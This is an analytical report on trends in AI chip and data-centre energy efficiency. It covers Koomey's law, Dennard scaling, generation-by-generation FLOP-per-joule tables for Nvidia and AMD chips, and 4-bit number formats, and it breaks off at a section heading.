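# Trends in AI computation per watt and how far they relax power limits

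## Computation per watt and what a fixed power supply means for AI

Computation per watt is how much calculation a computer does for each watt of power it draws. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train and run large models on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the biggest sites now draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. So far, AI's computing and its power use have grown together. Would AI progress stop if the electricity available to it stopped growing?

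The argument that a fixed power supply would limit AI progress starts from the prospect of AI systems doing more and more AI research, so that progress speeds itself up. This would require ever more computation, and because power plants and grid connections take years to build, the electricity supply would limit how fast progress could go. The main premises come from the AI developer Anthropic: capability rises predictably with the compute and energy used in training, the US AI sector will need at least 50 gigawatts (GW) by 2028, and the country's energy system is not ready for that. The counterargument is that computation per watt and capability per computation both rise every year.

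Lovins (2025), a critic of large power forecasts, recalls that in 1999 the US coal industry expected information technology to need half the nation's electricity by 2020, a forecast that proved far too high. But efficiency has not held down AI's consumption so far. Enlit World, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that power per AI task is falling at least tenfold a year, while electricity demand from AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. Users and developers used the savings to run more tasks and more demanding ones. If the power supply were fixed, such savings would be the main remaining source of growth in AI use.

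A fixed power supply is a harsh hypothetical. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports the IEA's finding that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centres. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), the US has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to the sites. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks US supply will probably keep up, because energy costs little compared with chips and operators who can afford the chips can also afford the power.

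### Terms and the basic identity

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. FLOP per joule measures how much computation a chip does per unit of energy. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP per joule equals FLOP/s per watt.

Chip makers publish a peak FLOP/s and a rated power, also called thermal design power, which is roughly the most a chip can draw for a sustained period. Dividing peak FLOP/s by rated power gives peak FLOP per joule. This figure depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, peak operations per second usually scale inversely with the number of bits, so going from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the peak. Utilisation is the share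 of that peak that a real workload achieves. Facility power is the data centre's total draw, including AI chips, the rest of the servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses.

The remaining terms concern software. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance: if this year's method matches last year's result with a third of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year. Putting the terms together:

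**effective compute per second = facility power × share reaching the chips × FLOP per joule × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency**

Growth rates multiply in the same way. Suppose in one year power doubles, chips do 1.4 times as much computation per joule (about the historical trend for leading chips), algorithmic efficiency doubles, and nothing else changes. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 2 = 5.6. If power stays flat instead, it still grows by a factor of 2.8. The doubling of algorithmic efficiency is only an illustration, and the real rate is much harder to estimate than the chip trend.

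Training records allow a rough check on the physical factors. Epoch AI, working with the electricity research institute EPRI, found that the power needed for frontier training runs (those for the most capable models of their day) had grown 2.2 times a year. Runs had also become 26% to 50% longer each year. Multiplying the growth in power (2.2), computation per watt (1.4) and duration (1.26 to 1.5) gives 3.9 to 4.6, close to the actual growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year. Without the growth in power, the same trends give 1.8 to 2.1 times a year. Even that depends on runs getting longer, and Epoch expects the lengthening to slow, since many runs already exceed 100 days and developers want short cycles.

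The identity holds exactly, but its factors affect one another. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use power. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs take less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai; experiments and abandoned models account for much of the rest. A power shortage could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well. But it could also speed up that progress, since a commenter on the LessWrong post *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck* argues that scarce electricity or hardware would push companies to look harder for compute-efficient methods.

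The hardware term in the identity, FLOP per joule, is an average over all the chips in use, so a new chip raises it only once installed. When the stock of chips is growing fast, new models soon make up most of it. With a flat power supply, operators would have to unplug working chips to free up power for better ones.

### Where a facility's power goes

Less than half of the electricity entering a typical AI data centre reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates the split for a facility at peak operation using three multipliers, taken mostly from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems. A server draws 1.53 times the power of its AI chips, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and interconnect. Switches and management computers outside the servers multiply that by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4, a figure known as peak power usage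 effectiveness, or peak PUE. Total power is therefore 2.44 times what the chips draw, so the chips receive about 41% of it. The rest of the server takes about 22%, other computing equipment takes 9%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses account for the remainder.

The chips' share of peak power varies between real sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for Google, Amazon and similar operators, which would raise the share to 48% if the other multipliers stayed the same. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives 50% to 60% for the largest cloud companies' data centres, but as a share of energy used rather than of peak power.

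Gains from cutting facility overhead are limited. If 40% of the power reaches the chips now, eliminating overhead would give a one-time gain of a factor of 2.5. Utilisation is also capped, at 100% of peak. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, observes that the big historical saving came from moving out of inefficient company server rooms into modern cloud data centres, where the major AI labs started. Mytton expects further gains from better chips, model designs, scheduling and utilisation. Long-run growth on a flat supply has to come mainly from algorithms and from FLOP per joule, which physics eventually limits.

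### A worked example: one gigawatt

A facility that draws 1 GW uses enough power for around a million US homes. If its total draw is 2.5 times the rated power of its chips, its chips are rated at 400 megawatts (MW) in total.

Suppose all of them are Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, puts the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt in 16-bit arithmetic. The peak rate of the whole facility is then:

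4 × 10^8 watts × 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule = 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s

No real training run sustains that rate. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, chosen for illustration, the rate falls to 2.24 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it would total about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 1.5 × 10^27 at 30% utilisation.

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The example facility, using chips that are no longer new, could do nearly four times as much in 100 days.

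A 1 GW supply can support more computation if the other terms change. Rahman lists a Meta chip, the MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, and filling the building with those would raise the total by half, to 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly double that, provided the model tolerates the lower precision and utilisation holds up. If better algorithms then halved the computation needed for a given result, the effective total would double again. Together, these changes would multiply the effective compute of the original run by about six without using more electricity.

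### How much power AI uses now

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the major manufacturers up to the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. For comparison, peak demand is around 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands. Epoch multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 for overheads, so the estimate is for all the chips running at full power and is higher than actual consumption.

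The total has risen since. Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined facility power of 20.4 GW, and estimates that they typically use 60% to 80% of capacity on average. In September 2026 the tracker covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If it still covers about half, world capacity is probably above 40 GW, but this is a rough inference because the share of computing may differ from the share of power.

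The largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its computing equipment has a capacity of 1,246 MW, excluding cooling and losses. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch bases its figures on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and estimates that about four in five of its site figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

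Sites of this size are not necessarily used for a single training run. In 2025, when the largest runs had just passed 100 MW, Epoch and EPRI projected that the power used by the largest runs would grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year and reach 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They did not model whether that much power could be supplied. Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW. A run at the upper end of the projection would therefore probably have to span several sites.

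### Four meanings of efficiency

Lovins describes AI's technical efficiency as quadrupling roughly each year, while Rahman reports growth of 40% a year. The figures do not conflict, because Rahman's covers only the theoretical performance of chips, and Lovins's can only plausibly be read as including software. Much disagreement about power limits comes from comparing different quantities like these, and four of them recur.

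| Measure | What it counts | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP per watt | Specified FLOP/s divided by the chip's rated power | Better chips, lower precision |
| Delivered FLOP per watt | Operations actually done, divided by facility power | The above, plus utilisation and lower overheads |
| Tokens per megawatt | Model output per second for each megawatt drawn | The above, plus memory, networking, serving software, smaller models |
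| Capability per watt | Performance on some task for the power used | All of these, plus better algorithms |

Delivered efficiency is far below peak efficiency. In the 1 GW example, the chips are specified at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, but the facility as a whole delivers 2.24 × 10^11, or 16% of that. The two figures can still grow at the same rate for years, because a constant overhead lowers delivered efficiency without changing its growth rate.

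Tokens per megawatt applies to running a finished model. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the count depends heavily on how the operator serves the model. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that a chip produces the most tokens in total when it handles many users' requests together in a batch. Each user then waits longer for each token. The tokens per second that one user receives is called interactivity. A tokens-per-megawatt figure means little without it, because the same machine can score high or low depending on how fast it serves each user.

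This measure can also diverge from FLOP because generating text depends on how fast chips move data as well as how fast they calculate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long, multi-step tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. These figures are totals, not per watt, but they show how far counting operations can understate growth in useful output.

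Capability per watt is the quantity most relevant to the argument about AI progress, and the hardest to measure. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level chosen. Price is an imperfect proxy for energy use because it also reflects hardware costs and profit margins. A more serious problem is that these figures describe how cheaply a new system can repeat what an older one could already do. A power-limited research process would need to do things no system has done before, and a hundredfold saving on last year's tasks does not imply a hundredfold gain on new ones.

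## Efficiency records from chip specifications, 1946 to 2026

ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, dates from 1946. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) reports that it drew 150 kilowatts and did a few hundred calculations per second, which is several hundred joules per calculation. KAIROS, the French supercomputer ranked first for energy efficiency in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026), does about 73 billion operations per joule. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of tens of trillions in 80 years, doubling about every 1.8 years. The pace has varied a good deal, and the recent pace is the one that matters for AI on a fixed power supply.

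### Koomey's law

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Stanford, built the standard long series of computing efficiency with Stephen Berard, Marla Sanchez and Henry Wong, and they published it in 2011. *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey, 2010) explains how they divided the number of computations each machine does in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it uses in that hour.

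The performance figures came from a history of computing by the economist William Nordhaus, or from benchmarks that the team scaled to match it. The power figures were measurements, not manufacturers' ratings. Some came from surveys that the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories published in the 1950s and 1960s. Others came from metering old computers at Microsoft's archives, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in a private collection and in the basement of Koomey's in-laws. For portable machines, the team subtracted the power used by the screen.

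Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, or 54% growth a year. For personal computers alone, the doubling time was 1.5 years. Vacuum-tube machines had improved faster, doubling every 1.35 years, and the change from tubes to transistors brought a further jump. This trend became known as Koomey's law. Koomey's explanation is that the changes that make a computer faster also make it more efficient. In both tubes and transistors, smaller parts hold less charge and signals travel shorter distances.

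A straight line on a logarithmic scale accounted for 98.3% of the variation in efficiency, but this close fit is weak evidence about any single decade. Efficiency rose by a factor of several hundred billion over the period, so a change of pace in the last few years would hardly affect the statistic.

### The slowdown after 2000

Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* returns to the 2011 data and finds that growth in efficiency at full load slowed after 2000, to a doubling every 2.6 years, or 31% a year. Sam Naffziger of the chip maker AMD then supplied data on AMD's products from 2008 to 2016, which lay almost exactly on the slower trend. Over ten years, doubling every 2.6 years multiplies efficiency by 14, compared with 76 for doubling every 1.6 years.

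Koomey and Naffziger argued that full-load efficiency is the wrong measure for most computers, because a laptop spends most of its time idle or asleep. Engineers had cut the power that idle machines waste, so efficiency in typical use had improved faster than efficiency at full load. AI data centres gain little from this because their operators keep their expensive chips busy, so the slower full-load trend is the relevant one for AI.

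Supercomputers also run close to full load, and their owners publish measured results. In *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, Koomey describes how he, Zachary Schmidt and Naffziger studied machines in the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers. A machine stays on the list for years, so they counted each one only once, in the year it started operating. Efficiency doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019. The rate was the same for the fastest machine, the top tenth and the whole set, although the trend fit the larger groups less closely.

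In *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found that maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, a slightly slower pace over a longer period. Their sample covered 9,682 machines from thirty TOP500 lists, according to AlphaGalileo's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. Performance doubled every 1.85 years over the same period, so the machines' power use must have grown by about 7% a year.

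Both supercomputer estimates are somewhat shorter than the 2.6-year doubling time that Koomey found for computers in general. A likely reason is that supercomputer builders adopted graphics processors (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which do many simple calculations at the same time. Every machine in the top ten of the June 2026 efficiency ranking uses them.

### Why falling voltage mattered

Almost all chips today use a transistor technology called CMOS. A CMOS logic gate uses energy mainly when its output switches between 0 and 1. Each switch charges or discharges the gate's wires and transistors, which takes energy proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance (the charge the parts hold per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Halving the voltage therefore saves three quarters of the energy, while halving the capacitance saves half.

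In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor, κ. National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives κ as typically 1.4 for each new generation of chips. Capacitance then falls by κ and V² by κ², so:

**energy per switch: 1/κ × 1/κ² = 1/κ³, or about 1/2.7**

The smaller gates also switch κ times faster, and κ² times as many of them fit on the same area. The power drawn by each square millimetre is therefore:

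**power density: κ² gates × κ switches per second × 1/κ³ energy = 1**

Each generation of chips could do about 2.7 times as much work on the same area with the same power, a pattern engineers call Dennard scaling.

Designers could not keep lowering chip voltages because transistors leak. A transistor that is switched off still passes a little current, since heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier that should stop them. The height of this barrier is the threshold voltage, and leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts it is lowered. Early designs had thresholds of around 800 millivolts, so leakage was too small to matter. Designers lowered the threshold along with the supply voltage in each generation, and by the 90-nanometre generation leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's power. From then on they could lower neither voltage much further. Cooling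 the transistors would reduce leakage, but the National Research Council judged that refrigeration usually costs more than it saves, except perhaps in large computing centres.

With the voltage fixed, shrinking a gate reduces only its capacitance, and the energy per switch falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.7. If a new generation arrives every two years, efficiency doubles about every four years, compared with every 1.4 years under Dennard scaling. The observed doubling time of 2.6 years lies between the two, so designers must have found savings that did not come from shrinking transistors.

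One energy saving came from using slower processors. The National Research Council compared Intel's i486 with its later Pentium 4 and found that, leaving aside improvements in manufacturing, the Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster but drew 23 times the power, so it used nearly 4 times as much energy per instruction. Running many slower processors in parallel can avoid much of this extra energy use. The council's committee expected the saving to be at most about tenfold.

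Specialisation offered larger gains. Among chips made with similar manufacturing technology, those designed for one task were roughly a thousand times more energy-efficient than general-purpose processors. Single-task chips skip much of the work of fetching instructions and moving intermediate results in and out of memory. The committee thought power would limit all computing systems within a decade and recommended more specialised designs. AI chips are an example of such designs, since they do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores or similar units, which are circuits that do little except multiply grids of numbers.

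### Two estimates for AI chips

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the efficiency of AI chips. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) put the doubling time at 3.0 years, with a range of 2.7 to 3.3, which is equivalent to 26% growth a year. A year later, Rahman, also at Epoch, found that the efficiency of leading chips grew 40% a year, doubling in about two years. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies efficiency by 10 and the faster one by 29.

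Much of the gap probably comes from the number format. The 2023 estimate uses 32-bit arithmetic, the one format with enough data points for a long trend. Rahman's uses 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, which is much closer to what AI developers run. The choice of format can change which chips look efficient. In 32-bit arithmetic, the best chip in the 2023 data was Nvidia's L40, at 0.3 trillion operations per joule. The H100 is less than a third as efficient in 32-bit, but it runs about 15 times faster in 16-bit, which makes its 16-bit efficiency nearly five times the L40's 32-bit record. A 32-bit trend therefore leaves out most of what Nvidia's engineers were working on.

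The samples also differ. The 2023 figure is an average trend across 43 chips that researchers had commonly used for machine learning since 2010, some of them made for gaming. A separate set of 1,948 general GPUs gave a similar doubling time of 2.7 years. Rahman follows the leading chips. A trend based on record holders can rise faster than one based on all products, and is more sensitive to a single unusual design, such as Meta's MTIA, which held the 16-bit record in 2024.

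Other work at Epoch AI found that GPUs' raw operations per second have risen by around 20% a year, with tensor cores and shorter number formats adding to that growth. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman reports that 16-bit performance has grown by 36% a year. These figures measure speed rather than efficiency, but they suggest that a large part of AI chips' progress has come from redesigning the arithmetic, and the rest from better transistors.

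*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers complete systems, reports that performance per watt in leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because operators installed more efficient chips. This rate falls between Epoch's two chip estimates. Power use doubled every year over the same period, so efficiency accounted for the smaller share of the growth in computing.

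### Chips by generation

The table below lists Nvidia's main data-centre chips since 2017, with some competitors. All rates are peak rates for dense arithmetic, in which the chip carries out every multiplication, even those by zero. The H100's figures come from Epoch AI's 2023 study and the MTIA's from Rahman. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gives the rates for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation. The other rows use the makers' published specifications.

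| Chip | Year | Rated power (W) | Trillion op/s, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Trillion op per joule, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 300 | 125 | – | – | 0.42 | – | – |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 400 | 312 | 624 | – | 0.78 | 1.6 | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 700 | 990 | 1,980 | – | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
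| Nvidia B300 (in GB300) | 2025 | 1,400 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 2,300 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 750 | 1,307 | 2,615 | – | 1.7 | 3.5 | – |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 1,400 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Meta MTIA | by 2024 | – | – | – | – | 2.1 | – | – |

The A100's 8-bit figure is for integer arithmetic because the chip has no 8-bit floating-point format. The 4-bit columns include only floating-point formats. Google's recent TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are missing because the companies publish the chips' peak rates but not their rated power.

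Rubin's power is the least certain number in the table. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a wiki entry that relies on a trade blog, lists two settings, about 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts. The table uses 2.3 because a chip normally reaches its peak rate at its highest power setting. If Rubin could sustain the same rates at 1.8 kilowatts, its efficiency would be 28% higher, at 2.2, 9.7 and 19.4 trillion operations per joule. The ranges below span the results for both power settings.

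The gain from one generation to the next depends on whether the number format stays the same:

| Step | Years | Gain at 16-bit | Gain at 8-bit | Gain using the shortest floating-point format on each chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 3 | 1.9× | – | 1.9× (16-bit both) |
| A100 to H100 | 2 | 1.8× | 1.8× | 3.6× (16-bit to 8-bit) |
| H100 to B200 | 2 | 1.6× | 1.6× | 3.2× (8-bit to 4-bit) |
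| B200 to Rubin | 2 | 0.8× to 1.0× | 1.7× to 2.2× | 1.7× to 2.2× (4-bit both) |

Efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic rose 5.4 times between the V100 and the B200, or 27% a year, but has not risen since. Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 at this precision and is probably less efficient. The efficiency of AMD's chips has also barely risen, from 1.7 trillion operations per joule in 2023 to 1.8 trillion in 2025.

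Chip engineering is still improving. On the B200, going from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the rate, as expected from halving the number of bits. On Rubin, it more than quadruples the rate. Nvidia evidently gave much more of the new chip to short formats, which need less circuitry and less energy per operation, and let 16-bit arithmetic lag. For developers who can use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, Rubin is a clear improvement. For work that needs 16 bits, it is faster but saves little or no energy.

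The gain is much larger if newer chips can use lower precision. From the V100 at 16 bits to Rubin at 4 bits, operations per joule rose by a factor of 37 in nine years, or 49% a year. Better 16-bit efficiency contributed a factor of 4.2, and the switch from 16 to 4 bits on Rubin contributed a factor of 8.75, about 60% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

Efficiency gains from shorter number formats are close to ending. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, finds little or no room to go below the 8-bit and 4-bit formats now common. Between the B200 and Rubin, the first pair of generations in which the shortest format stayed at 4 bits, the best available efficiency gain was about twofold or less, down from more than threefold.

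Part of the increase in chip performance has come from using more power. Rubin does 32 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the V100, but it draws nearly 8 times as much power. An operator with a fixed amount of power would therefore get about four times as many operations per second from Rubin chips as from V100s.

### Whether the 40% trend has held

Rahman published the 40% figure in October 2024, when Meta's MTIA held the 16-bit record at 2.1 trillion operations per joule. Two more years of 40% growth would have raised the record to about 4.1 trillion by late 2026. The best 16-bit figure in the table is 2.25 trillion, for the B200. A Google TPU could conceivably be much better, but to match the trend it would have to be nearly twice as efficient as anything from Nvidia or AMD.

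For 8-bit arithmetic, growth comes closer to 40% a year. That rate, starting from the H100 in 2022, would lead to 10.9 trillion operations per joule in 2026. Rubin reaches 7.6 to 9.7 trillion, or growth of 28% to 36% a year. The 4-bit data cover only the two years from the B200 to Rubin and show growth of 30% to 47% a year, depending on Rubin's power setting. The lower end is more plausible, for the reason already given. A developer who moved from 8-bit numbers on the H100 to 4-bit numbers on Rubin would have gained 52% a year in operations per joule.

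Efficiency has therefore continued to grow by 40% a year only for users who kept moving to lower-precision number formats. At a fixed precision, the efficiency of recent AI chips has probably grown by around 30% a year, close to what Koomey and Naffziger found for ordinary processors after 2000.

Epoch AI still gives 40% a year in its November 2026 overview, but adds that efficiency doubles approximately every 2.7 years. These figures do not match, because growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. The overview's example is closer to the lower rate. Epoch AI puts the B200 of 2024 at roughly three times the efficiency of the A100 of 2020, which works out to 32% a year.

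If the power supply stays flat, it matters whether efficiency grows by 30% or 40% a year. At 30%, computation multiplies by 3.7 over five years and 14 over ten. At 40%, it multiplies by 5.4 and 29 over the same periods.

Measured efficiency in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations, has almost stopped improving. The record rose less than 1%, from 72.7 billion operations per joule in November 2024 (TOP500, 2024) to 73.3 billion in June 2026. The top machines on both dates used the same Nvidia chip, the GH200, which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation.

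Newer AI chips would not have helped much. Wccftech lists Rubin at 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second. At 2.3 kilowatts, that is only 14 billion operations per joule, a fifth of what KAIROS achieves as a whole system. The same chip does about a thousand times as many operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, so a "FLOP per watt" figure for Rubin that doesn't state the number format could be off by a factor of a thousand.

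The supercomputer record may also have stalled because few new machines are appearing. TOP500 (2026) reports that only 27 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever. The fastest machine, China's LineShine, uses only ordinary processors and does 52 billion operations per joule, well short of the record, according to IT-Online. The supercomputer rankings are no longer a good guide to the efficiency of AI hardware, since the companies that buy the newest chips in bulk are buying them for other number formats.

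### What specifications leave out

Real workloads fall short of the peak rates. Epoch AI's 2023 study puts typical utilisation at 20% to 70% in AI training and at 5% to 20% for common supercomputing workloads. High utilisation may become harder to sustain. The study found that chips' memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can move data to and from memory, doubled only about every four years, while computing performance doubled every 2.3 years.

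The newest chips have narrowed that gap but not closed it. The H100 moves about 3.3 terabytes per second and Rubin moves 22, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Dividing by rated power gives 4.7 billion bytes per joule for the H100 and 9.6 billion for Rubin. Data movement per joule doubled in four years, while 8-bit operations per joule rose 2.7 times, so work that depends mainly on memory gains less from the new chip than the arithmetic figures suggest.

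Another error is to compare a sparse figure for a new chip with a dense figure for an old one, which overstates the progress. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip two out of every four values when those two are zero, and the company often advertises the resulting sparse rate, which is up to twice the dense one. A model benefits only if its developers have arranged its zeros in the required pattern.

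Nvidia's advertised fivefold gain for Rubin may come from comparing a sparse rate with a dense one. Nvidia promotes 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for running models, five times the figure for the GB200, the version of the B200 that it sells together with an ordinary processor. Lockwood, a researcher who keeps public notes on data-centre hardware, labels the 50 quadrillion as sparse, while the implied GB200 figure of 10 quadrillion is dense. For training, Nvidia gives Rubin 35 quadrillion, 3.5 times the GB200 figure, which looks like the proper comparison. Nvidia rates the GB200's GPU at up to 1.2 kilowatts and Rubin draws nearly twice that, so on the training figures Rubin performs about 1.8 times as many operations per second per watt.

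Rated power is also an imprecise measure of the power a chip uses. Data-centre builders use it to work out how much heat their cooling must remove, and it includes a safety margin that varies between chip makers. Epoch AI notes that a chip's momentary peak is often higher than its rating and its average draw lower, and advises against using the ratings for exact comparisons. Differences in how companies set their ratings could easily explain the small gaps in the table, such as that between Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI300X at 16 bits, but not a gain of 3.6 times between generations.

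The ratings also leave out the power used by the rest of the facility. This overhead seems to have had little effect on the rate of improvement so far, given that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* traced nearly all the gains in complete systems to the chips. That could change if networks had to grow faster than the chips they connect.

Finally, datasheets describe new chips, but many of the chips in service are older. Epoch AI found that leading AI chips since the V100 had stayed in use for training frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, a chip of that age does about a third as much work per joule as a new one. An operator with a fixed power supply could gain that difference by replacing old chips. For example, a site full of H100s that switched to Rubin would do about 2.7 times as many 8-bit operations on the same power. But the operator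 would have to buy a complete set of new chips, and could repeat the gain only when the next generations had arrived.

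## Experiments with lower-precision arithmetic

Shorter number formats account for more than half of the rise in peak operations per joule since 2017. That gain is useful only if models trained or run on shorter numbers perform as well as those using longer ones. Researchers test this by training the same model in two formats and comparing the results.

### Why fewer bits save energy

A digital multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper. To multiply two n-bit whole numbers, it multiplies each bit of one by each bit of the other, then adds up the n² small products. Halving the number of bits removes about three quarters of this work. Adding, storing and moving numbers take energy roughly in proportion to n, so halving the bits saves only about half the energy of those operations.

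The standard figures, for chips made with 45-nanometre technology, come from *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014) by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google updated them for 7-nanometre chips in 2021, and John Hennessy's 2026 lecture slides at Stanford still use that update. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Operation | 45 nm (pJ) | 7 nm (pJ) |
|---|---|---|
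| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 1.48 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 0.34 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| Reading 64 bits from a small cache | 10 | 7.5 |

Multiplying 32-bit integers takes 16 times as much energy as multiplying 8-bit integers on a 45-nanometre process, and 21 times as much on a 7-nanometre process. These ratios are close to the 16 expected if energy grows with the square of the number of bits. The ratio is smaller for floating-point numbers because the circuit multiplies only their mantissas, which hold the digits, and not their signs or the exponents that set their size.

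Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. On 45-nanometre chips, fetching one byte from a small cache took about six times as much energy as an 8-bit multiplication, and fetching it from memory outside the chip took at least 800 times as much. Halving the number of bits cuts the energy of multiplication by about three quarters but the energy of moving data by only about half, so the overall saving should lie between the two. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* assumes that energy use falls with the square of the number of bits, which makes its estimated efficiency ceiling for 4-bit arithmetic about 17 times its ceiling for 16-bit.

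### How a 4-bit format works

Four bits can represent at most 16 different values. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) describes Nvidia's 4-bit format, which the company's Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) support in hardware. One bit holds the sign, two the exponent and one the mantissa. The possible values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

The numbers inside a model rarely fit the range of a 4-bit number, so a chip using NVFP4 stores them in blocks of 16 that share an 8-bit scale. A 32-bit scale, shared by the whole grid of numbers, keeps the block scales within the range of an 8-bit number. The block scale adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 uses about 4.5 bits for each.

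Quantising a block means converting it to the short format. The software divides the block's largest absolute value by 6 to get the scale, divides every number by the scale, and rounds to the nearest possible value. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.75 and the grid-wide scale is 1. The block's scale is then 0.125, and five of its numbers come out as follows:

| Original | Divided by 0.125 | Stored as | Recovered value | Error |
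|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 | 0% |
| 0.33 | 2.64 | 3 | 0.375 | 14% |
| −0.20 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.1875 | 6% |
| 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 31% |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A single outlier makes this much worse. If the same block also contained a 3.0, the scale would rise to 0.5. The 0.33 would become 0.25, the −0.20 would become −0.25, and both of the smallest numbers would become zero.

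NVFP4's small blocks limit the effect of an outlier, which reduces the precision of only the 15 other numbers in its block. MXFP4, an older 4-bit format, uses blocks of 32, and its scales can only be powers of two. If the largest number in a block is 0.9, the ideal scale is 0.15, which maps 0.9 to 6, the largest 4-bit value. NVFP4 can store a scale of 0.156, but MXFP4 has to round up to 0.25 to keep 0.9 in range, which leaves the value 6 unused.

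### Which parts of training use 4 bits

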